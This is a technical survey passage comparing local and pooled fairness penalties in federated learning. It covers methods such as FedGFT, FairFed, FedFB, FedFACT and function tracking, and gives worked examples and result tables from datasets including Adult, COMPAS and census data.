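Hamman and Dutta used FedAvg to train a small neural network on the Adult dataset without a fairness penalty. The network had two layers of 32 units, and each client made two passes over its data per round. They first divided the records between two clients in three ways: at random, with a very uneven gender mix, and with mostly high-earning men and low-earning women at one client and mostly low-earning men and high-earning women at the other.

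| Division of records | Pooled (bits) | Average local | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven gender mix | 0.0431 | 0.0014 | 0 | 0.0431 | 0.0014 |
| Opposite income patterns | 0.0317 | 0.1761 | 0 | 0.0317 | 0.1761 |

The second row is a counterexample to Theorem 4, since the average local penalty is below the pooled penalty although masked disparity is positive.

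Even a few hundredths of a bit can correspond to a considerable parity gap. Hamman and Dutta's Lemma 1 shows that the absolute gap is at most $\sqrt{0.5\,I(A;\hat Y)}/\big(2q(1-q)\big)$, where $q$ is the fraction of women. Women make up 33% of the dataset, so 0.0359 bits allow a gap of up to 30 percentage points.

The two clients stayed the same size as the gender mix was varied step by step, so the fraction of women at one client determined the fraction at the other.

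| Women at first client | Pooled (bits) | Average local | Difference | Unique | $I(\hat Y;S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0342 | 0.0262 | 0.0080 | 0 | 0.0080 |
| 20% | 0.0364 | 0.0336 | 0.0028 | 0.0064 | 0.0028 |
| 33% | 0.0340 | 0.0340 | 0 | 0.0340 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.0413 | 0.0368 | 0.0045 | 0.0023 | 0.0045 |
| 66% | 0.0325 | 0.0185 | 0.0140 | 0 | 0.0140 |

The two penalties can be fairly close even when unique disparity is low. At 50% women, unique disparity is only 0.0023 bits, but the average local penalty is still 89% of the pooled penalty because redundant and masked disparity, both large, nearly cancel.

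The last column, the information a prediction gives about a person's client, shows where the remaining difference comes from. For any three variables,

$$I(A;\hat Y) - I(A;\hat Y\mid S) = I(\hat Y;S) - I(\hat Y;S\mid A).$$

In every row of the table, the difference on the left equals $I(\hat Y;S)$ to four decimal places, so $I(\hat Y;S\mid A)$ must be almost zero. The model therefore predicted high incomes for nearly the same fraction of women at both clients, and likewise for men. Each client's parity gap nearly equaled the pooled gap, so a penalty on the squared gap would have had almost the same value locally as on the pooled data.

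The penalties differ in bits because mutual information also depends on group sizes. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 8% of women and 26% of men at both clients, a gap of 18 points. If women make up 10% of one client's records and 56% of the other's, the pooled penalty is 0.036 bits and the average local penalty is 0.029 bits. The client with fewer women has a local penalty of only 0.014 bits, although its gap is the same.

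The opposite income patterns instead make the average local penalty much larger than the pooled penalty. Hamman and Dutta started with a version of this arrangement that had no exceptions at either client, then shuffled more and more records between the clients. Before shuffling, the average local penalty was 0.164 bits, about eleven times the pooled penalty of 0.015. With fully shuffled records, the two were nearly equal, at 0.040 and 0.037 bits. Shuffling also reduced $I(\hat Y;S\mid A)$ from 0.170 to 0.003 bits, which means that the model's predictions for people of the same gender came to depend much less on the client.

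With ten clients and moderately uneven gender mixes, the average local penalty was again close to the pooled penalty. The pooled penalty was about 0.04 bits in every case, and the two differed by less than 0.002 bits.

### Limiting both gaps

If the two penalties differ, a developer may want to limit both. Hamman and Dutta calculate the highest accuracy any model could reach under given limits on the pooled penalty and the average local penalty. They hold the actual joint distribution of group, client and true outcome fixed and search over all possible ways of assigning decisions. This is a convex problem, so a solver can find the global optimum. Accuracy depends mainly on the pooled limit when redundant disparity dominates and on the local limit when masked disparity dominates. On synthetic data with a very uneven gender mix, a model that satisfies both kinds of fairness perfectly can be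 at most 64% accurate.

Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, set one limit on the pooled gap and a separate limit for each client. Their criterion, which they call equalized odds, compares how often the model classifies women and men correctly within each true class. If each client holds the same share of all the women as of all the men in every class, a limit of 0.05 at each client keeps the pooled gap at or below 0.05, so a pooled limit of 0.05 is unnecessary. If those shares differ, the pooled limit can exclude models that meet every client's limit.

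## What happens when clients train with their own penalties anyway?

Local penalties are easy to adopt because they need no change to FedAvg, but a bank cannot tell from its own data whether its gap widens or offsets the pooled gap.

Suppose two equally large banks have balanced shares, and the parity gap is +0.20 at Bank 1 and −0.08 at Bank 2. They contribute +0.10 and −0.04 to the pooled gap, which is therefore 0.06 in favour of women. Bank 2's squared penalty is lowest when its own gap is zero, so training with that penalty pushes its contribution from −0.04 towards 0. If its contribution reaches 0 while Bank 1's stays the same, the pooled gap rises to 0.10. The gradient of the pooled penalty instead pushes Bank 2's contribution towards −0.10, where the pooled gap would be zero.

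The harm can last because the banks share one model, and most changes to it affect both. If the model could adjust each bank's decisions separately, Bank 1 would close its gap too, and the harm would be temporary. Suppose a training step would move Bank 1's gap from 0.20 to 0.21 and Bank 2's from −0.08 to −0.04. Local training would favour this step because the average local penalty falls slightly, from 0.0232 to 0.0229. But the pooled gap rises from 0.06 to 0.085, which doubles the squared pooled penalty. With these starting gaps, the two penalties move in opposite directions for every small change that moves both gaps in the same direction and Bank 2's more than 2.5 times as far as Bank 1's. This happens because, by the variance formula, the average local penalty also includes differences between the banks.

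A client with members of only one group has no local penalty, so it trains for accuracy alone. If all clients are like this, training with local penalties is plain FedAvg, however large $\lambda$ is.

### A perfect model that every client penalises

Rychener and colleagues tested local penalties on synthetic data that extend their two-client counterexample to ten clients. Each client has 200 records, about half from each group, with ten features per record. At five clients, the features average +1 in group 0 and −1 in group 1, and at the other five these averages are reversed. The correct label is 1 if a record's features sum to more than zero.

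A model that adds up the features is always right. It is also globally fair, because half of each group gets a positive prediction. But at any single client, it gives a positive prediction to 99.9% of one group and 0.1% of the other, so the local gap is 99.8 percentage points.

The clients trained a logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the features. Such a model is exactly fair at each client only if its weights add up to zero, because otherwise the two groups' scores have different averages. But then the weighted sum is statistically independent of the unweighted sum of the features, which determines the label, so the model's predictions carry no information about the label and are right only half the time.

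Rychener and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 100 and averaged the results over ten random seeds. With the pooled penalty, accuracy stayed high even for large $\lambda$, as it did when a single server trained on all the data. The local penalty distorted the model considerably, and lowering the clients' own gaps did not reliably lower the pooled gap.

The test is a best case for the pooled penalty. The features have the same pooled distribution in both groups, so every model is globally fair apart from chance differences in the sample. The pooled penalty therefore has almost nothing to correct and should reduce accuracy very little. The experiment measures how much a local penalty can needlessly reduce accuracy, but measuring how well the pooled penalty removes real unfairness requires other data.

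In a further test, with $\lambda$ fixed at 50, they varied how alike the clients were by drawing some of each group's records from the other group's distribution. As the clients became less alike, their method continued to perform well, while the local penalty did worse. The decline is gradual because the squared MMD grows with the square of the difference between the distributions. If 60% of a group's records come from its own distribution and 40% from the other's, a given model's local penalty is only 4% of what it would be without mixing. The results were similar with six clients with 50 to 250 records each.

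### Can clients choose their limits more cleverly?

Instead of using a penalty, each client could set a limit on its own gap. *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* proves that when clients have different gender mixes, there are some data for which the most accurate model within these limits has a positive pooled gap, whatever limits the clients choose. Strict limits remove the local part of the gap but can leave the composition part, while loose limits allow a larger gap if it makes the model more accurate. A developer with all the data in one place could always reach a gap of zero.

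Under certain conditions, the pooled gap is even larger if clients train separately and combine their models only at the end. In the paper's example, two clients of equal size each have as many women as men. Each person has a single feature $x$, and those with $x$ above zero are more likely than not to have a positive outcome. At the first client, $x$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 70 for both women and men. At the second, the standard deviation is 1, and the mean is 3 for women and −1 for men. The combined model's approval probability for each person is the average of the two clients' models' probabilities.

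The first client's model approves everyone with $x$ above zero, which is fair at that client. Among the second client's people, it approves 99.9% of women and 16% of men. The second client has half of all the people, and the first client's model has half the weight in each decision, so this 84-point gap produces a pooled gap of about 0.21. The pooled gap can remain even if the second client makes its own model perfectly fair. The first client has no reason to change its model, because the model is already fair on that client's own data.

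### FairFed: local training with different averaging weights

FairFed, by Ezzeldin and colleagues, keeps local training but changes how the server averages the models. Clients may use any method to reduce unfairness on their own data. In each round, the server also computes the pooled gap $G$ from the clients' contributions, and each client compares it with its own gap $g_k$. Clients whose gap is close to the pooled gap gain weight:

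$$v_k \leftarrow v_k - \beta\Big(\Delta_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i\Big), \qquad \Delta_k = |G - g_k|.$$

Here $v_k$ is client $k$'s weight in the average, which starts as the client's share of all records, and $\beta$ controls how fast the weights change. The server then rescales the weights to sum to one. The idea is that a client whose data show the same unfairness as the pooled data will correct it in the right direction.

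If three equally large banks with balanced shares have gaps of 0.12, 0.03 and −0.06, the pooled gap is 0.03. The distances $\Delta_k$ are then 0.09, 0 and 0.09, and their average is 0.06. With $\beta = 1$, the second bank's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.39, and the other two banks' weights fall to 0.30.

With only the two banks from the start of this section, FairFed leaves the weights unchanged, because the pooled gap of 0.06 is 0.14 away from both local gaps, 0.20 and −0.08. It also never adjusts the weights in the admissions table, where both departments have a gap of zero and are therefore equally far from the pooled gap of −0.48. In general, once all clients have the same local gap, the weights stop changing, however large the pooled gap is.

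This also explains why FairFed did badly on the synthetic data of Rychener and colleagues, who combined it with a local MMD penalty. In that data, the pooled gap is zero for every model, and the ten local gaps are the same size, five positive and five negative. Apart from chance differences, every client is equally far from the pooled gap, so FairFed averages the locally penalised models with equal weights.

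If a client's fairness gap is undefined because it lacks one of the groups, FairFed uses the difference between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy as $\Delta_k$. The client is still included in the average, but its weight no longer depends on fairness.

### FedFB: the same correction at every client

*Improving Fairness via Federated Learning* proposes a different fix, FedFB, based on FairBatch, a method that Roh and colleagues developed for pooled data. FairBatch gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight in the training loss. If the model approves women too rarely, for example, FairBatch raises the weight of women who repay, so that wrongly rejecting them adds more to the loss, and lowers the weight of women who default. It does the opposite for men.

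In FedFB, each client sends the server its part of the signed gap along with its model. The server adds up the parts, adjusts the example weights and sends the same ones to all clients. In the two-bank example, the model favours women overall, so both banks give more weight to women who default and to men who repay. Bank 2's own gap favours men, so its local penalty would have opposed this correction.

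FedFB computes the gap from each group's training loss. The loss is only a substitute for counting errors, so the true gap may not be zero even when the computed gap is.

The paper's experiments are close to a controlled comparison because the local, federated and pooled versions all use FairBatch. In the local version, each client sets weights from its own gap. The networks had only four hidden neurons, and the results are averaged over five runs. Adult had two clients, COMPAS (a dataset on reoffending by criminal defendants) had two that differed by age, and Bank (a dataset of bank customers) had three. In the table, the gap is the largest difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate.

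| Dataset | FedAvg: accuracy, gap | Local FairBatch | FedFB | FairBatch on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 88.6%, 0.406 | 82.3%, 0.305 | 72.5%, 0.051 | 72.6%, 0.028 |
| Adult | 82.9%, 0.153 | 80.1%, 0.123 | 80.4%, 0.028 | 81.4%, 0.010 |
| COMPAS | 65.5%, 0.167 | 59.5%, 0.059 | 60.6%, 0.086 | 61.6%, 0.036 |
| Bank | 89.8%, 0.026 | 89.3%, 0.017 | 88.3%, 0.000 | 88.3%, 0.000 |

On Adult, local FairBatch lost nearly three points of accuracy and removed only a fifth of the gap, while FedFB removed four fifths of it at about the same accuracy. On COMPAS, local training had the smaller gap, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. The models trained separately and combined at the end also did better on Adult than the theory might suggest. They had a smaller gap (0.034) and higher accuracy (82.5%) than local FairBatch with FedAvg.

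### The same penalty, local and pooled, on real data

Rychener and colleagues compared a local and a pooled MMD penalty on two real datasets, using a small neural network with 16 hidden units. One dataset, Communities and Crime, has 99 features for each of 1,994 US communities. The task is to predict whether a community's violent crime rate is above the national average, and the two groups are communities whose share of Black residents is above or below the median. Each state with at least four communities was a client.

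The pooled penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and statistical parity than the local one, and came close to training on all the data in one place. FairFed did equally well, even though its clients used a local penalty. Rychener and colleagues saw no significant effect from setting $\beta$ to 0.5, 1 or 2, so it is unclear how much FairFed's changing weights contributed to its performance. They also tested a method that protects the worst-off mixture of clients, which is a form of client fairness, but it did not make the model fair between groups.

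The COMPAS experiment used data on 5,278 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with race as the sensitive attribute. The data was split by age across three clients, with one holding defendants aged up to 25, one those between 25 and 45, and one those over 45. At high accuracy, the local and pooled penalties performed about as well as centralised training. Reducing the parity gap below 0.1 with the local penalty greatly lowered accuracy, while the pooled penalty still performed about as well as centralised training down to a gap of about 0.05. FairFed did well but did not match the pooled penalty. FedFB reached small gaps with some loss of accuracy, and its settings could not be adjusted to accept a larger gap and keep more accuracy.

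When Rychener and colleagues increased $\lambda$ further, their own method lost accuracy and its gap grew. They attribute this to noise, because clients estimate the pooled penalty from a sample of 100 predictions per group. In a separate test, 20 predictions per group gave poor results at large $\lambda$, but 50 were enough, which makes noise a less obvious explanation for the trouble with 100. Another possible cause is that clients reuse the same sample for 50 passes over their data, while a strong penalty moves the model away from the one that produced the sample. To keep the comparison fair, Rychener and colleagues did not retune the step size or the sample size.

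The local and pooled runs on these datasets differed in learning rate as well as penalty. Clients used a rate of 0.01 with the pooled penalty and 0.05 with the local one. On the synthetic data, both runs used 0.05, so a difference in learning rate cannot explain the result there.

### Reweighing is not a local penalty

Two years earlier, Wang and colleagues had compared their pooled method, FedGFT, with FedAvg, FairFed and *local reweighing*. Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, weights the records so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. Suppose a bank has 50 women, of whom 20 repaid, and 50 men, of whom 30 repaid. If repayment did not depend on gender, 25 of each would have repaid. Each woman who repaid therefore gets a weight of $25/20 = 1.25$, and each man who repaid gets $25/30 \approx 0.83$.

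They used Adult with race as the sensitive attribute, COMPAS with gender, and CelebA, a set of face photos on which the model had to recognise smiles equally well in women and men. They divided each dataset among ten clients at three levels of similarity between clients and repeated every experiment 20 times. The table gives the absolute parity gap in percentage points at the lowest and highest levels of similarity.

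| Dataset | Clients | FedAvg | Local reweighing | FairFed | FedGFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | least similar | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Adult | most similar | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| COMPAS | least similar | 4.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| COMPAS | most similar | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| CelebA | least similar | 14.7 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| CelebA | most similar | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 6.4 |

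FedGFT had the smallest parity gap throughout. Its accuracy was usually within about a point of FedAvg's, but on CelebA with the least similar clients it was 88.9%, compared with 91.4% for FedAvg. Wang and colleagues ran a version of FairFed in which a client's weight shrinks exponentially with the distance between its gap and the pooled gap. This version was unstable on Adult. With the least similar clients, its accuracy averaged 67.9%, compared with 79.8% for FedAvg, and varied widely between repetitions.

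FedGFT probably beat reweighing because it penalises the fairness gap directly, while reweighing fixes its weights before training, without using the model's predictions. The penalty's failure to split across clients is a less likely explanation. When clients are nearly alike, local and pooled penalties almost coincide, yet reweighing trailed by 2.3 points on Adult and 4.5 on COMPAS. With the least similar clients, where a failure to split should matter most, it trailed by only 1.2 and 2.4 points. Testing a local version of FedGFT's penalty would have separated the two explanations.

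Results for equal opportunity were more mixed. On CelebA, reweighing had the smallest gap at all three levels of client similarity. Its gaps were 1.3, 0.4 and 0.2 points, compared with 1.7, 0.7 and 0.3 for FedGFT, but these differences are within the margin of error. On Adult with the most similar clients, reweighing nearly doubled the gap, from 3.3 points under FedAvg to 6.5. Reweighing balances outcomes between groups, which targets statistical parity and can worsen equal opportunity even when clients hardly differ.

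### Training with clients that have only one group

FedGFT still works when each client holds only one group, because every client can compute its contribution to the pooled gap. Wang and colleagues tested this on COMPAS with gender as the sensitive attribute.

| Method and clients | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, both groups at each client | 65.7% | 8.0 | 6.7 |
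| FedGFT, both groups at each client | 65.0% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| FedGFT, one group per client, $\lambda = 10$ | 62.5% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| FedGFT, one group per client, $\lambda = 20$ | 61.1% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| FedGFT, one group per client, $\lambda = 100$ | 53.0% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The pooled penalty reduced both gaps, but it lowered accuracy much more than with mixed clients. At $\lambda = 100$ the model was barely better than chance. Part of this loss may be unrelated to fairness, since FedAvg itself can lose accuracy when clients' data differ so much. Wang and colleagues give no result for FedAvg with one group per client, so one cannot tell how large that part is.

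### FairFed and FedFB in other tests

Ezzeldin and colleagues tested FairFed on Adult with gender as the sensitive attribute, at five levels of similarity between clients. Without any correction, the equal-opportunity gap was about 0.17 to 0.18 in favour of men. The best local method kept it within 0.014 of zero at the four higher levels. Local training fell behind only at the lowest level, where the groups were most unevenly spread, with a gap of 0.052, compared with 0.017 for FairFed and 0.019 for FedFB.

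They also used census data on 1.66 million people to predict incomes above $50,000, with the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as clients. The fraction of white people ranged from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont. Local reweighing made the model slightly less fair than FedAvg did, raising the equal-opportunity gap between white and non-white people from 0.062 to 0.066. FairFed reduced it to 0.050. In a smaller study that predicted stress among hospital nurses, with three occupational groups as clients, local reweighing cut the gap between women and men from 0.199 to 0.064 and FairFed cut it to 0.004, but all the models were right less than 57% of the time.

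Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Server Steps In*, tested both methods again on census data divided by state. They report these parity gaps:

| Task and sensitive attribute | FedAvg | FairFed | FedFB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.093 | 0.084 | 0.059 |
| Employment, sex | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Health, sex | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.029 |
| Income, race | 0.208 | 0.218 | 0.197 |

FedFB reduced the gap in all four tasks, while FairFed increased it in three. This fits their designs, since only FedFB gives every client a correction based on the pooled gap. On income and race, the FairFed result contradicts Ezzeldin and colleagues, who found that FairFed lowered the parity gap from 0.102 to 0.089. On employment, FairFed also lost ten points of accuracy, which suggests that training went wrong for reasons that have little to do with fairness.

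Yu and colleagues propose EquFL, a method in which clients do nothing about fairness. The server saves the shared models from the first half of training and constructs 1,000 artificial records that would have changed the model in a similar way if it had been trained on them. For the rest of training, it uses these records to compute a fairness correction and adds it to the clients' combined update.

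One experiment compared EquFL with adding a fairness term to each client's own objective, using income as the outcome and sex as the protected attribute. The local term lowered the parity gap from 0.093 to 0.087, or by 6%, while EquFL lowered it to 0.027. However, EquFL's accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 74.9% for FedAvg, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger correction. The single result for the local term doesn't show how far a heavier penalty would have closed the gap, or how much it would have reduced accuracy.

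## What must clients exchange to train the pooled penalty?

Most common penalties apply an outer operation to a quantity that does split across clients. Write such a penalty as $\Psi(v)$ with $v = \sum_k v_k(\theta)$, where client $k$ can compute $v_k$ from its own data and the group totals. For the squared parity gap, $v$ is the gap and $\Psi$ is the square. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla \Psi(v) = \sum_k \Psi'(v)\cdot\nabla v_k(\theta).$$

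Client $k$ can compute $\nabla v_k$ alone, but $\Psi'(v)$ depends on every client's data. The clients therefore send their $v_k$ to the server, which adds them up and returns $\Psi'(v)$. If the clients treat this factor as a constant while they train, the gradient splits into one term per client. The factor is correct only for the model at which the clients computed their $v_k$, so the server has to recompute it every round.

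How much the clients must send depends on the size of $v$, which is a single number for the parity gap and a curve for the MMD.

### One number: FedGFT

Wang and colleagues use this principle in FedGFT. Let $F_k = G_k/\nu_k$ be client $k$'s contribution to the pooled gap divided by its fraction of all records, so that $G = \sum_k \nu_k F_k$. Because the metric is proper, each client can compute $\nabla F_k$ from its own data and the group totals. For a penalty $J(|G|)$, the chain rule gives their Theorem 5.1:

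$$\nabla J(|G|) = C\sum_k \nu_k \nabla F_k, \qquad C = \operatorname{sign}(G)\,J'(|G|).$$

If $J$ is the square, $C = 2G$. A round that follows the theorem exactly has four steps.

1. The server sends the model, and each client returns its $F_k$.
2. The server computes $G$ and sends $C$ to all clients.
3. Each client trains on $L_k + \lambda C F_k$, with $C$ fixed.
4. The server averages the resulting models.

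In the example of the two banks that contribute $+0.10$ and $-0.04$ to a pooled gap of 0.06, the server sends $2 \times 0.06 = 0.12$, and each bank multiplies this by the gradient of its own contribution. The training step discussed earlier moves Bank 1's gap from 0.20 to 0.21 and Bank 2's from −0.08 to −0.04, so their contributions rise by 0.005 and 0.020. To first order, this raises the penalty by $0.12 \times 0.005 = 0.0006$ through Bank 1 and $0.12 \times 0.020 = 0.0024$ through Bank 2, or 0.0030 in total. Both banks now compute an increase for this step, whereas Bank 2's local penalty fell. The squared pooled gap rises by slightly more, $0.085^2 - 0.06^2 = 0.0036$, because the gradient does not account for the curvature of the square.

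In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues penalised the absolute gap, for which $C$ is only a sign. The correction therefore stays at full strength however small the gap is, and reverses whenever the gap changes sign. If the gap is squared instead, the correction shrinks as the gap closes. On COMPAS, the two penalties did not differ significantly in accuracy or fairness, but training was much more stable with the squared gap, which Wang and colleagues recommend.

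They also prove that FedGFT converges, meaning that the gradient of the penalised objective approaches zero. If the step sizes shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, the smallest expected squared gradient over $T$ rounds falls at least as fast as $\log(T)/\sqrt T$. This result (Theorem 5.3) assumes that each client takes one step per round, but in the experiments each client made a full pass over its data. The proof also requires a smooth objective, and the absolute gap is not smooth at zero.

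A further assumption is that the average squared size of the clients' gradients is at most a fixed multiple of the squared size of their average gradient. Under this assumption, every client's gradient must be zero wherever the average gradient is zero, which is rarely the case when clients have conflicting data.

The theorem lets a subset of clients train in each round, but it assumes the correct $C$, so every client must still report its contribution. Suppose the server picks one of the two banks at random each round and estimates the pooled gap from that bank alone. The estimate is correct on average, but Bank 1 then trains with its own gap of 0.20 as the factor and Bank 2 with −0.08, which amounts to training on the average of the local penalties. The error arises because the same bank supplies both the gap and the gradient.

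### When the number is out of date

During a round, a client minimises $C F_k$ with $C$ fixed. This is a signed gap, so the fairness term can keep decreasing after the gap reaches zero.

Suppose a one-parameter model has a pooled gap of $2\theta$, so the squared penalty is $4\theta^2$. We ignore the prediction loss, start at $\theta = 0.3$, and set the step size times $\lambda$ to 0.05.

| Local steps | Gap if the factor is renewed at every step | Gap if the factor stays fixed |
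|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.36 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.60 |

The first step is the same in both columns. With two steps per round, the fixed factor closes the gap faster than a renewed one. With five, the gap keeps its size but changes sign every round, and with six it grows. Whether the gap closes depends on the product of the step size, $\lambda$ and the number of local steps, so a developer who raises $\lambda$ may have to reduce the number of local steps between exchanges.

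The prediction loss usually reduces the overshoot. Wang and colleagues found that FedGFT's results on COMPAS hardly changed when clients made one, two or five passes over their data per round.

### A few multipliers: FedFACT

A penalty's correction is proportional to the remaining gap, so it corrects the model only while a gap remains. Lagrange multipliers avoid this because they accumulate while the model exceeds the limit and stay at about the same level once it respects the limit.

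FedFACT, by Zhang and colleagues, sets a limit on the pooled gap and a separate limit on each client's own gap. All clients share the multipliers for the pooled limit, while each client updates the multipliers for its own limit locally. The method covers statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, with any number of groups and classes. For statistical parity with two groups and two classes, it uses eight shared multipliers, two for each combination of group and class, because the group's rate for that class can be above or below the overall rate.

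In the training-time version, the multipliers set the weight that the loss gives each kind of error for members of each group. Each client trains two models on this weighted loss, one shared and one personal, and combines their predictions. It sends the server its update to the shared model and its contribution to the pooled gaps. The server averages the updates, adjusts the shared multipliers and returns both to the clients.

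The other version adjusts a trained model's decisions without retraining it, so clients and server exchange only multipliers. For two classes and statistical parity with only a pooled limit, it uses one cut-off per group, the same at every client. Suppose half of all applicants are women, the model approves men at a higher rate, and the net multiplier on the gap is 0.05. Minimising the error rate plus 0.05 times the gap then means approving women whose probability of repaying exceeds 0.45 and men whose probability exceeds 0.55. The bank must know each applicant's gender to apply these cut-offs, and anti-discrimination law may not let it use that information. The version that works during training needs gender only for training.

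Zhang and colleagues set all limits to 0.01 and averaged five runs. The table gives accuracy, the pooled gap in statistical parity and the largest gap at any client. ENEM contains results from Brazil's national school-leaving exam.

| Dataset | Clients | FedAvg | FedFACT during training | FedFACT after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 2 | 69.7%, 0.277, 0.359 | 61.2%, 0.041, 0.073 | 67.3%, 0.014, 0.064 |
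| Adult | 5 | 84.5%, 0.177, 0.231 | 82.0%, 0.001, 0.040 | 82.7%, 0.013, 0.027 |
| CelebA | 5 | 89.1%, 0.144, 0.131 | 86.2%, 0.038, 0.047 | 87.1%, 0.009, 0.017 |
| ENEM | 5 | 72.5%, 0.216, 0.219 | 68.3%, 0.049, 0.049 | 71.2%, 0.006, 0.020 |

Changing the decisions after training was more accurate on every dataset, probably in part because this method uses each person's group. Training with multipliers missed the pooled limit of 0.01 by a wide margin on three datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute such misses to the limited number of records. That can't be the whole explanation, since changing the decisions after training came close to the limit on the same data.

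The guarantee for training (Theorem 4) concerns the average of the models from all $T$ rounds. Together with the average multipliers, it comes within

$$\epsilon = \bar\rho + \frac{16 B_d^2}{\sqrt T}$$

of an equilibrium in which neither the model nor the multipliers could do better. Here $B_d$ is the largest total the multipliers may reach, and $\bar\rho$ measures how far the clients' models fall short, on average, of the best response to the current multipliers. The theorem does not bound $\bar\rho$, and for neural networks nobody can guarantee that it is small. The second term shrinks slowly. Even with $B_d = 1$, it takes 25,600 rounds to fall to 0.1, which is as large as ten percentage points of error.

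FedFB's shared example weights function similarly to multipliers. Declearn, an open-source Python library for federated learning from the French research institute Inria, implements both FedFB and FairFed.

### A sample of scores: function tracking

For the squared MMD, $v$ is the total curve over all scores. No client can send a whole curve, but clients can send scores from which everyone can estimate it. Rychener and colleagues call their method *function tracking*. Let $\bar S$ and $\bar T$ be the scores of a random woman and a random man from the pooled data under the model $\bar\theta$ that starts the round. The curve is

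$$w(z) = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(\bar S,z) - \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(\bar T,z).$$

A round works as follows.

1. The server sends $\bar\theta$. Clients apply it to some of their records and return the scores, sorted by group.
2. The server combines the scores into one sample for women and one for men, and sends both samples to every client.
3. Each client estimates $w(z)$ as the average similarity of $z$ to the women's scores minus its average similarity to the men's.
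4. Each client trains on $L_k + \lambda f_k$, where $f_k$ evaluates the fixed curve at the client's own scores.
5. The server averages the models.

In terms of group shares, the client function is

$$f_k(\theta) = \frac{2}{\nu_k}\Big(\omega_k^0\,\mathbb{E}\,w(S_k) - \omega_k^1\,\mathbb{E}\,w(T_k)\Big).$$

The scores $S_k$ and $T_k$ change as the client trains, but $w$ does not. For the samples to represent the pooled data, client $k$ has to supply a fraction $\omega_k^0$ of the women's scores and $\omega_k^1$ of the men's, or the server has to weight the scores accordingly.

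Lemma 4.1 shows that at $\theta = \bar\theta$, the clients' gradients add up, on average over the samples, to the gradient of the squared MMD. Every term of the squared MMD compares two people's scores, and a change in the model changes both. By the product rule, the gradient has one part in which only the first score changes and another in which only the second does. These parts are equal because the kernel is symmetric, so it is enough to hold one score fixed and double the result. Each client can therefore compute its gradient by varying only its own scores and holding fixed the scores it compares them with, which can come from any client.

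The sum of the client functions matches the squared MMD in gradient but not in value. At the start of the round, the sum is twice the squared MMD, just as the terms $2G \cdot G_k$ add up to twice the squared gap.

This does not contradict the impossibility result, because $f_k$ depends on the other clients' data through $w$. With the two swapped normal distributions, for example, $w$ is zero everywhere, so neither bank corrects anything.

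The estimate is correct on average even for small samples, because $f_k$ is linear in $w$ and random errors in $w$ cancel out over many rounds. This would not be true if the penalty were the MMD rather than its square. The gradient of the MMD has the MMD in its denominator, and dividing by a noisy estimate creates a systematic error, which is largest when the groups are nearly equal.

Small samples still make the estimate of $w(z)$ noisy, and $\lambda$ multiplies that noise. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, the standard error of $w(z)$ is at most 0.16 with 20 scores per group, 0.10 with 50 and 0.07 with 100. When the model is nearly fair, the true curve is close to zero, so noise of this size can be larger than the curve itself. This fits the finding that 20 scores were too few at large $\lambda$ and 50 were enough.

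Suppose every woman scores 0.8 and every man 0.2 at the start of a round, and the kernel is $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$. The fixed curve pulls each group's scores towards where the other group's scores started, so with enough local steps the groups can pass each other.

| Women's score, men's score | Squared MMD | Total of the client functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.33 | −0.66 |

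The pooled penalty is lowest when the gap between the groups is zero. The client functions keep falling past that point, all the way to a complete swap of the groups' positions, which is as unfair as the starting point.

The gradient is therefore unbiased at the start of a round and biased from the second local step on. The bias grows with the distance the model has moved, which is limited by the number and size of the steps and the size of the gradients. Rychener and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that function tracking preserves a convergence guarantee for FedAvg. Since the penalised objective is generally not convex, convergence here means the gradient approaches zero, and the model reached need not be the best one.

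The extra communication is small. With 100 scores per group, each client receives 200 additional numbers per round. A network with 99 inputs and one layer of 16 hidden units has 1,617 parameters, so the scores add about 12% to what the server sends, and the fraction is negligible for larger networks. Together, the clients send the server 200 scores. But these scores belong to individual people, so sending them discloses a different kind of information than sending a client's single contribution to a gap.

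The method also covers other criteria with small changes. For equal opportunity, clients send scores only for people who repay, and for risk parity they send losses instead of scores.

### A vector of random features: KFFL

Clients can also describe the curve with a fixed number of averages. Rahimi and Recht showed in 2007 how to approximate a kernel with random waves. Draw $D$ random frequencies $u_s$ and shifts $b_s$, and define the features

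$$\varphi_s(z) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(u_s z + b_s), \qquad s = 1,\dots,D.$$

If the frequencies come from a standard normal distribution and the shifts are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, the sum $\sum_s \varphi_s(x)\varphi_s(y)$ equals $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$ on average. *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2026) describes the federated version, but for personalised models rather than fairness. The server draws the frequencies and shifts once and shares them with the clients. Each client averages the features over its own data and sends back the resulting vector.

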